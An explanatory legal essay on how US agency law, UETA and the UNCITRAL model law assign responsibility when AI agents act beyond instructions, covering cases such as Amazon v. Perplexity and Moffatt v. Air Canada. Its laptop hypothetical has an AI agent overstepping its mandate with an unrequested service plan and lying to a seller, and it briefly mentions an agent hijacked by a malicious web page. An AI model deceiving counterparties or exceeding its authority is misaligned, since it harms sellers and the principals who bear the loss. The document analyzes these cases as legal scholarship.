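# Who is responsible when a principal accepts an AI agent's unauthorized action

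## What do principal, agent, authority and ratification mean?

Agency law determines when one person's act legally counts as another's. A company can sign a lease or sell a bicycle only through people, and agency law treats what they do as the company's own act. The agent is the person who acts, and the principal is the person the agent acts for. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or harms. Many disputes start when an agent does something the principal never authorized and a third party wants the principal to honor it or pay for it.

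Companies and individuals now hand such work to AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to take actions toward a goal, such as buying goods, sending messages or changing files. Sometimes the software goes past its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user can object, but if they keep what the agent obtained or leave it running, it is less clear who is responsible to the people the act harmed or bound. The law firm Venable, in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, notes that US courts had not yet squarely addressed how agency doctrine applies to such software. Most answers about AI agents therefore rest on analogy with human agents.

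In computer science, as Riedl and Desai explain, an "agent" is an artificial entity that pursues an objective by changing its environment, usually in a loop of observing and acting. In law, by contrast, an agent is one side of a relationship between two persons. A program can fit the technical definition without fitting the legal one, and whether software can ever be a legal agent is a separate question.

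### Principal, deployer and developer

When the agent is software, two more roles matter. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer puts it to work. The deployer is often also the principal. The agent's mandate is what the principal has authorized it to do, including any limits.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of these roles, with "provider" as the term for the developer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who uses a shopping agent to buy their own groceries is therefore a principal in the sense used here, but not a deployer under the Act. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both a provider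 and a deployer.

Colorado has a comparable division. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and puts disclosure and recordkeeping duties on companies that build or deploy AI systems for consequential decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Such statutes allocate regulatory duties, but common law, which US judges make case by case, still mostly determines whether an agent's purchase binds the buyer.

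### What a Restatement is

The usual summary of US common law on a subject is a Restatement, written by the American Law Institute, a private organization of legal experts. The Institute writes Restatements mainly for courts, and aims to give the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it (American Law Institute, 2025). The second option leaves the drafters some room to improve the law. Each Restatement consists of numbered rules, which lawyers call the black letter, followed by comments and drafters' notes. The current one on agency is the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (American Law Institute, 2006), which courts cite as the Restatement (Third) of Agency. It replaced versions from 1933 and 1958.

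Legislatures do not enact Restatements, which have no binding force of their own, but courts rely on them heavily. In *Relying on Restatements*, Balganesh (2022) counted nearly 10,000 judicial citations to Restatements of all kinds. He found that judges often parse the wording as they would a statute's. He considers this a mistake because the wording only condenses earlier judicial opinions. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2015 that modern Restatements "are of questionable value, and must be used with caution."

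The Restatements carry particular weight in agency law. Deborah DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits them with making the states' rules more alike. She adds that cases in the seven states with agency statutes often have the same outcome as they would at common law. DeMott is not neutral, since she was the Third Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter. But Westbrook (2024), in *From Fidelity to Precarity*, also finds that courts widely follow it, although some states decline to adopt parts of it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has applied it as the federal common law of agency, as the American Law Institute reported in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018). A rule in the Third Restatement is therefore good evidence of what a US court would decide, though a lawyer still has to check that state's law.

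### Agency and actual authority

Under § 1.01, agency is a fiduciary relationship in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. The principal must show that it consents to the agent acting for it and under its control, and the agent must consent too. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal*, last updated in July 2026, more plainly defines an agent as someone who works for another person by express or implied agreement and under that person's control or right of control. It requires neither pay nor a written agreement.

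What the parties call their relationship also matters little. DeMott points to *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a California ballot initiative wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not the state's agents, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and neither the state nor its citizens controlled what they did.

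An agent's actual authority limits what the agent may do for the principal. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that express what the principal wants. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", since nobody can spell out every step. In an example from H2O's *Agency Law* (2025), part of an open online casebook, a shop owner gives an assistant five dollars for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account. The assistant probably lacked actual authority to buy the machine.

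Real cases depend on smaller differences. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which H2O reproduces, a son had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for about ten years. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers in the office while she stayed in her room. The papers included an agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign whatever admission required, but not the arbitration agreement, because it was optional.

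A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite conclusion about a similar arbitration agreement in *Northern Health Facilities v. Batz* (2014). A blind man had told the nurse that his wife should sign for him, and he was present while she read and signed the papers. The court found that he had expressly authorized her to sign.

An agent also has a duty under section 8.09 to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott notes that an agent who exceeds authority must compensate the principal for the loss. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent who may spend $100 on a courier spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. This remedy fails when the agent is a program with no money and no legal standing. Venable makes the same point about liability to third parties, noting that an AI agent cannot share the blame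 as a human agent who exceeds authority can. The loss therefore has to fall on the principal, the third party or the developer.

### Apparent authority

A third party usually does not know what the principal told the agent. Section 2.03 therefore gives an agent apparent authority, a power to affect the principal's legal position, when the third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", so the agent's own assurances are not enough. The nursing home in *Koricic* also failed to establish apparent authority. The mother had done nothing to suggest that her son could sign an arbitration agreement, and the court thought no reasonable person would expect to find one among admission papers.

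Private limits on an agent's authority do little to protect a principal if the agent appears authorized to outsiders. Westbrook describes *Kidd v. Thomas Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which an employee had authority to hire a singer only on unusual payment terms. He gave her the more generous contract customary in the trade, and Judge Learned Hand held the company to it.

### Vicarious liability

Besides making contracts, agents can commit torts, which are civil wrongs such as fraud or careless injury. Under vicarious liability, a principal can owe damages for an agent's tort without being at fault. The main form is an employer's liability under § 2.04 for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment.

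Section 7.07 defines "employee" and "scope of employment." An agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. Brokers and outside attorneys can be agents without being employees, since the client controls the result they aim for and leaves the method to them. An employee acts within the scope of employment while doing assigned work or following a course of conduct that the employer controls. An independent course of conduct is outside that scope if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. According to Westbrook, several states prefer the 1958 test, under which a court also considers whether the work took place substantially within authorized limits of time and space.

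An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having approved it. As early as 1853, the Supreme Court held a railroad responsible for an engineer who had negligently driven on the wrong track. The employee is also liable, so the injured person can normally sue both.

### Ratification and the four routes to liability

Actual and apparent authority depend on the circumstances when the agent acted, while ratification happens afterwards. Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as the principal's unilateral expression of assent to be bound by an unauthorized act. Refusing to be bound is called repudiation. Separate tests determine which words or conduct amount to ratification and how much the principal must know.

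A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), from the same casebook, gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver despite knowing that he drives blindfolded. The shop is liable for the cars he hits because it was negligent in hiring him. The same rule, § 7.05, covers negligent training, supervision and retention of an agent.

That makes four routes by which an agent's act can cost the principal money:

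| Route | What decides it | When it arises | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal authorized the act | The agent's reasonable belief, resting on what the principal communicated to the agent | When the agent acts | § 2.01 |
| The act looked authorized | The third party's reasonable belief, traceable to the principal | When the third party deals with the agent | § 2.03 |
| The principal ratified the act | The principal's later assent | After the act | § 4.01 |
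| The principal was careless | The principal's own care in choosing, training, supervising and keeping the agent | Before the harm occurs | § 7.05 |

Authority, apparent authority and ratification can each bind the principal to a contract. A principal who is careless under § 7.05 owes only damages for the harm that carelessness caused. An employer's vicarious liability is separate from these four because it requires neither permission nor fault, but it applies only where the agent counts as an employee. A narrower rule, estoppel, covers a person who carelessly or knowingly lets someone rely on an agency relationship that does not exist.

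A claimant needs only one ground for holding the principal responsible, and failing on one does not rule out the others. In the Ninth Circuit's *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc.* (2022), a cruise seller had hired a marketing firm that made prerecorded calls, allegedly without the recipients' consent. The apparent authority claim failed because nothing in the record showed that the people who answered had reason to connect the call with the cruise seller before the marketer transferred them. The court still sent the case back on ratification because the seller had kept accepting customers from the calls. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but treating apparent authority and ratification as separate grounds is standard.

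### The fifty laptops

A firm tells its AI agent to buy 50 laptops at no more than $1,000 each. The seller's list price is $1,050. The agent falsely tells the seller that the firm is a school, and the seller agrees to $940. The agent also adds a $6,000 service plan that the firm didn't ask for. The laptops arrive and the firm's manager accepts them.

The laptops alone cost $47,000, which is $5,500 below list price and within the firm's limit for laptops. The service plan brings the order to $53,000, which is $3,000 over that limit and $500 more than 50 laptops would have cost at list price without a plan.

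The seller wants payment for the plan and, once it learns the truth about the school, the discount back. Several questions follow:

- Is the software an agent in the legal sense, or a tool through which the firm itself dealt with the seller?
- Did the instruction to buy laptops cover the service plan or the lie, and could the seller reasonably have thought that it did?
- By accepting the laptops, did the manager also accept the plan and the false statement?
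- Does the answer change if the manager had read the agent's log, had seen only the invoice, or had chosen not to look?
- Can the firm keep the laptops and refuse the plan?
- If the firm leaves the agent running and it tells the next seller the same lie, is the firm's position worse?
- Should the firm have had a check that would have stopped the order, and does it owe the seller anything for not having one?
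- Can the firm or the seller recover from the developer?

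## Is an AI agent a legal agent or a tool?

Under the Third Restatement, the software that ordered the fifty laptops is a tool. Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and § 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organization, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. According to comment e to that section, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." When a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty equipment.

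Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, takes the same view of machines and programs, even those that serve as intermediaries. He calls the term "electronic agent" oxymoronic. The term comes from the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model statute on software contracts, and covers programs that act for someone without human review at the time. Such a statute can hold a user to an automated act without making the program a legal agent.

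Greater capability alone would not make software a legal agent, because software cannot owe a legal duty of loyalty. Agency also requires the agent's consent, which, as Kleinberger explains, courts judge by outward signs. If a landowner asks someone to be her broker and he puts up a "For Sale" sign, he has consented by starting the job. An AI agent that starts work when prompted looks much the same from the outside, but consent makes someone an agent only if they can take on an agent's duties.

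The words "at present" leave room for change, and courts may not need a single answer for every purpose. Kleinberger says "Is X an agent of Y?" is usually a bad question because it leaves out the legal consequence at stake. His example is Mr. Jaggers, the lawyer in Dickens's *Great Expectations*, who delivers money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry thanks back. Jaggers seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money, but not for receiving messages. By the same reasoning, a court could treat software as an agent when deciding whether a spending limit protects the buyer, and as a tool when someone sues over an injury.

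### How the answer changes the laptop dispute

If the software is a tool, its order for the $6,000 service plan is the firm's own order, as if the manager had typed it. Under contract law, the order's effect then depends on what a reasonable seller would have understood. The firm's private instruction to buy only laptops makes no difference unless the seller knew or had reason to know of it. The firm can't repudiate the order as someone else's unauthorized act, and accepting the delivery doesn't ratify anything, because the firm was a party to the contract from the start.

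The firm can still argue that it made a mistake, but US courts generally release a party from a contract for its own mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 50,000 laptops from a ten-person firm might qualify, but an ordinary service plan probably would not.

If the software is an agent, the firm's instructions matter much more. A court would first consider actual authority, and the instruction to buy laptops probably did not cover the service plan. The court would then consider apparent authority, which the software might have if the firm had given it a company purchasing account with no visible restrictions. If the software had neither kind of authority, the plan does not bind the firm unless the firm ratifies it. The court would need to decide whether the manager accepted the plan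 by accepting the laptops only in that case.

Treating the software as an agent can therefore protect the firm at the seller's expense. In tort, it can instead increase the firm's liability. If courts treated software as an employee, its user could be vicariously liable for harm it caused, whereas the user of a tool is usually liable only for their own carelessness.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) mention a real company whose AI systems quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honored the quotes. If the systems were legally tools and the quotes amounted to offers, any customer who had accepted one already had a contract, and the chief executive was only performing it. If the systems were agents without authority to set those prices, he may have had a choice, and honoring the quotes would have been ratification.

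Courts would have to adjust some agency rules to apply them to software. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and a judge may not want to decide whether a program believes anything. The judge could instead ask how a reasonable person would have read the same instructions.

### Can anyone ratify a program's act?

Under § 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if whoever did it "acted or purported to act as an agent" on that person's behalf. A thief who sells a stolen car as his own does neither, so the car's owner cannot become the seller by ratifying the sale.

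The 1958 Restatement was stricter and required the actor to have purported to act for the person who later ratified, as English law still does. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant had authority to buy wheat up to a set price for himself and another firm jointly. He paid more and bought in his own name. The other firm agreed the next day to take the wheat at that price, but later refused delivery. The House of Lords held that the seller could not sue the firm, because the merchant had never told the seller he was buying for anyone else. Under § 4.03 the firm could probably have ratified the purchase, since the merchant had in fact been acting for it.

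Whether this rule covers AI agents can be argued either way, because there is so little US authority on them. On a strict reading, a program cannot act as an agent because it lacks the legal capacity to be one, and § 4.01's phrase "done by another" refers to another person. Ratification would then never apply to what an AI agent does, and disputes would be decided under contract law and statutes. On a looser reading, a program that tells a seller it is ordering for a named firm has purported to act as the firm's agent, whatever its legal status.

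Ratification can still apply under the strict reading if a person uses the software while acting for the principal. If an employee who may spend $10,000 has an AI agent place a $53,000 order, the employee is the agent and the software is the employee's tool, so the company can ratify what the employee did. A business that runs an AI agent as a service is also a legal person, and it might be its customer's agent if it agreed to act for the customer and under the customer's control. The customer could then ratify the business's act even though the software made the purchase. The service's terms would matter, but a clause disclaiming agency would not settle whether the business was the customer's agent.

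### Proposals to change the rule

Legal scholars have proposed several alternatives to the Restatement's approach, which differ in how much of agency law they would carry over to AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works and found two broad descriptions of AI agents, one as an autonomous system or tool for reaching a goal and the other as the agent of a particular principal.

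In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that courts could treat a program as its user's agent in making contracts without recognizing it as a person. Roman law offers a precedent, since slaves had no legal personality but could make some contracts that bound their masters. The best argument for this approach is that it divides losses more sensibly than treating every program as a tool, which makes the user bear the loss from almost every error. Under agency rules, a seller who could easily have seen that an order exceeded the program's authority would bear the loss. Chopra and White also distinguished between badly specified instructions, wrong inferences about what the user would accept, and malfunctions, because different parties may be best placed to prevent each.

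The main objection is that the seller loses a remedy it would have against a human agent. Under § 6.10, a person who claims to contract for a principal but lacks the power to do so generally owes the other side damages. A program cannot pay damages, so if the firm is not bound by the service plan, the seller may have nobody to sue except perhaps the developer.

Anat Lior applied the analogy to torts in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She would hold the humans behind an AI system strictly liable for the harm it causes, much as employers are liable for their employees. An injured person would not have to find out what went wrong inside the model, which may be impossible for an outsider. But an employer is liable partly because it controls how the employee works. The developer of a shopping assistant can control how it works and fix its defects, while the user has little control and cannot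 fix them.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adapts agency law and the economics of delegation to AI. Human agents can also know more than their principals, use discretion, serve other interests and pass work to subagents. Principals usually respond by paying for good work, monitoring the agent and punishing breaches. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on software that acts quickly and in ways people struggle to interpret, and that AI agents therefore need new technical and legal institutions. His approach helps identify weaknesses in delegation without settling whether software is a person, but it is less useful to a judge deciding whether the firm owes $6,000 for a service plan.

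Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treat it as a software specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Their best argument is that engineers can restrict what a program can do, while a principal must mostly rely on incentives and penalties to restrain a human. They also found that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they recommend adding these duties to AI models' training. However, a specification cannot determine who bears the loss when a program fails to meet it.

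*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or personhood. The argument is strongest when an AI agent does something that no human intended but that would be a crime if a human did it. A legal duty on the AI agent would set a standard that developers could build to and regulators could test against. The obvious objection is that nobody can fine or imprison a program, so people would still have to enforce the duty against its developer or user. The proposal also would not by itself make the program an agent under § 1.04, which requires the capacity to hold rights as well as duties.

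Only Chopra and White's proposal, of these, directly addresses whether a program's unauthorized purchase binds its user. For now, a company that buys through an AI agent should expect a court to start from comment e and treat the purchase as the company's own. The company can argue in the alternative that the software was an agent and exceeded its authority.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered whether an AI agent is a tool, although under a hacking statute. Perplexity is an AI startup whose web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on websites at the user's direction.

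Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court understood the product to work. After the browser loads an Amazon page, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The Assistant then carries out those instructions in the browser. Only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The court also observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

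Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Software identifies itself to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks. Late in 2025 it also sent a cease-and-desist letter, and Perplexity accused it of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

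Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The injunction never took effect because Chesney had delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17 while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

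On appeal, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari, which would make the software the user's tool. When someone shops on Amazon with Safari, it argued, nobody thinks that Apple has accessed Amazon, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different comparison, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and the company then enters, according to Stockopedia. That is closer to hiring a company to do the shopping.

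On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The Supreme Court had defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one. The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. It also found that Perplexity had not entered through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

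The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for similar reasons. That statute defines access more broadly, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. The court considered Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

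The judges limited their decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on the existing record. Cooley says the result could differ for an AI agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers.

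The decision interprets the word "access" in a hacking statute and its California counterpart. The court did not rule on ratification, or on whether a user must pay for something an AI agent bought against instructions. The dispute was between a website and a developer, over shopping that users had asked for. The reasoning fits comment e, since the court refused to treat the software as a person and attributed its act to the user. But entering a website is different from agreeing to buy something, so a later court could accept that the user accessed Amazon and still hold that the user never agreed to a particular purchase.

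On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August decision relied heavily on how Comet works, so evidence that it works differently could change the outcome.

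### When a website withdraws permission

"Authorization" means something different in hacking law than in agency law. An agent's authority comes from its principal, while permission to use a computer system usually comes from the system's owner. A customer can allow an AI agent to use their Amazon account, but Amazon can still object.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their login details. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is accessing the site without authorization. The *Perplexity* court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. *Power Ventures* had mostly concerned authorization, and had assumed without much analysis that the company accessed Facebook's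 servers. An AI agent that runs in its developer's data center and logs in to websites from there looks more like Power Ventures than Comet. The hacking statute might therefore apply to only one of two developers whose agents do the same shopping for the same customer.

The *Perplexity* court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms are a contract with the customer, so if the AI agent is the customer's tool, the customer may breach the contract by using it on a site whose terms prohibit AI agents. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now sue users under the hacking statutes or other theories. He worries that people could face serious liability if they don't check whether they have permission to use each site they visit. But he also sees why the law might support site owners who have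 made their wishes clear.

Contract claims can be expensive, as an earlier dispute shows. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data from a website was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

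Developers may also be liable on grounds other than hacking. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. By his account, the brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that courts may look closely at how much a developer helps its users, and may treat the developer as the responsible party if that help passes a point nobody has yet defined.

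A customer who keeps what an AI agent bought ratifies the purchase for themselves, but cannot consent on behalf of a website that bans AI agents. The site's own conduct may matter more. A seller that fills an order knowing an AI agent placed it has a weaker basis for objecting later. But if the seller could not tell because the software did not identify itself, it accepted the order without knowing that its ban applied.

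## Can a company disown what its automated system did?

A company can rarely escape a contract by blaming its computer. Statutes in nearly every US state treat an automated order as the order of whoever used the system, and courts have rejected versions of this excuse since at least 1972. These rules often settle a dispute before ratification comes up. But most of them developed around systems that made errors in permitted work, and they apply less clearly when an AI agent does something its principal had expressly forbidden.

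### No human reviewed the transaction

The main US statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model text by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule on automated contracts.

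UETA also uses the term "electronic agent", but the drafters' official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, a version of UETA § 14, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A company therefore cannot avoid a contract merely because no employee intended it at the time. In the drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

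Section 9 determines whose act an electronic order is. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the drafters' comments give three examples:

- Someone types their own name on an emailed purchase order.
- An employee, "pursuant to authority", types the employer's name.
- A computer that someone has programmed to reorder stock within set parameters issues an order in that person's name.

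The employee in these examples has authority to place the order. The drafters did not mention authority for the computer, although the computer in their example did exactly what its owner had programmed it to do.

Even when an order is attributed to a company, Section 9 of UETA leaves the order's effect to its context, the parties' agreement and other law. The drafters stressed that UETA is not a general contracting statute. A company can also show that an order was not its own, for instance because a hacker sent it. An order is harder to classify when a malicious web page has hijacked the company's AI agent, because the company's own software places the order but follows an outsider's instructions.

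The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, takes a similar approach. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislatures, which must enact it before it has legal force. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, it attributes them to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

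The user in this sense is often not the company that operates the software. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. That person need not have known about each step. For the fifty laptops, the buyer is the obvious candidate, even if a technology company ran the AI agent on its own servers.

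Courts reached comparable results long before these texts. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered a car insurance policy that had lapsed in August 1969 because Bockhorst had not paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent collected the check at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to a regional office without mentioning the accident or the time of payment.

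State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, 44 minutes before the accident. The company mailed the notice on October 10. By then a claims adjuster and a claims superintendent knew what had happened and doubted that the policy covered it, but State Farm did not tell Bockhorst so until November 18.

State Farm argued that it had not knowingly given up its right to refuse coverage, because the policy was reinstated by "the unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". Judge Alfred Murrah wrote in the court's opinion, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court held State Farm to the policy.

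The court decided the case on waiver, the intentional surrender of a known right, although that sentence reads like a general rule that computers bind their owners. Waiver requires full knowledge of the facts, and the court found that State Farm had it. The policy division may not have known about the accident before it entered the payment into the computer, but the court attributed the claims staff's knowledge to the company. The court also found that the reinstatement was avoidable, since State Farm conceded that it would not have entered the payment if the local agent had reported the accident. *Bockhorst* is therefore weaker authority against a company whose staff did not know what its software was doing.

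### The outcome was a mistake

UETA gives less help to a company whose software makes an error than to a person who makes an error while dealing with that software. Under § 10, an individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, they must promptly notify the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

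That rule covers only human errors, so it does not help a company whose own electronic agent turns 100 into 1,000. The company has a special remedy only if both sides had agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, the company followed it, and the other side would have caught the error if it had followed it too. Otherwise, the company has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom releases a party from its own error.

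Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law offers a more specific defense, although countries can enact the rest of the model law without it. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The defense covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising output from a system working as designed. It might therefore help the owner of a hijacked AI agent, provided the seller should have noticed something wrong.

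It would probably not help the firm that received the $6,000 service plan. Sellers routinely offer such plans with laptops, so the seller would have no reason to suspect from the order that the buyer did not expect one. The false statement that the firm was a school is different, because there the seller wants to undo the discount. If the statement counts as the firm's own, US contract law generally lets the seller cancel the deal if the statement was material and induced the seller to agree, even if nobody at the firm knew it was false.

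When both sides use software, it is harder to decide who knew about a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system after a password change, so its software stopped importing prices from other exchanges and few orders remained. The exchange then wrongly treated some customers' collateral as inadequate and automatically used their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency, at the best price available.

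B2C2 offered the best available price. Its programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers would never knowingly have agreed to such prices. The majority rejected this defense. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the judges looked to the state of mind of the person who had programmed B2C2's system. They asked whether he had known that a trade at the fallback price could happen only through the other side's mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake. They found that he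 had not. They also thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious. The difference could decide a dispute over an AI agent's order. Suppose a seller's program accepts an order for 50,000 laptops from a ten-person firm. The majority would look at what the seller's programmer had in mind, perhaps years earlier, while Lord Mance would ask what a sensible salesperson would have thought on seeing the order.

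The majority's approach is also hard to apply to an AI model, because the model can respond differently to the same request and its developers could not have predicted a particular purchase. A court might instead look to the person who gave the AI agent its task. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would have determined a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started it. The drafters left the rule out, so judges would have to decide what matters in each case.

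### The software acted on its own

Air Canada raised a broader defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

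British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", as Patel (2026) recounts in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. He won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

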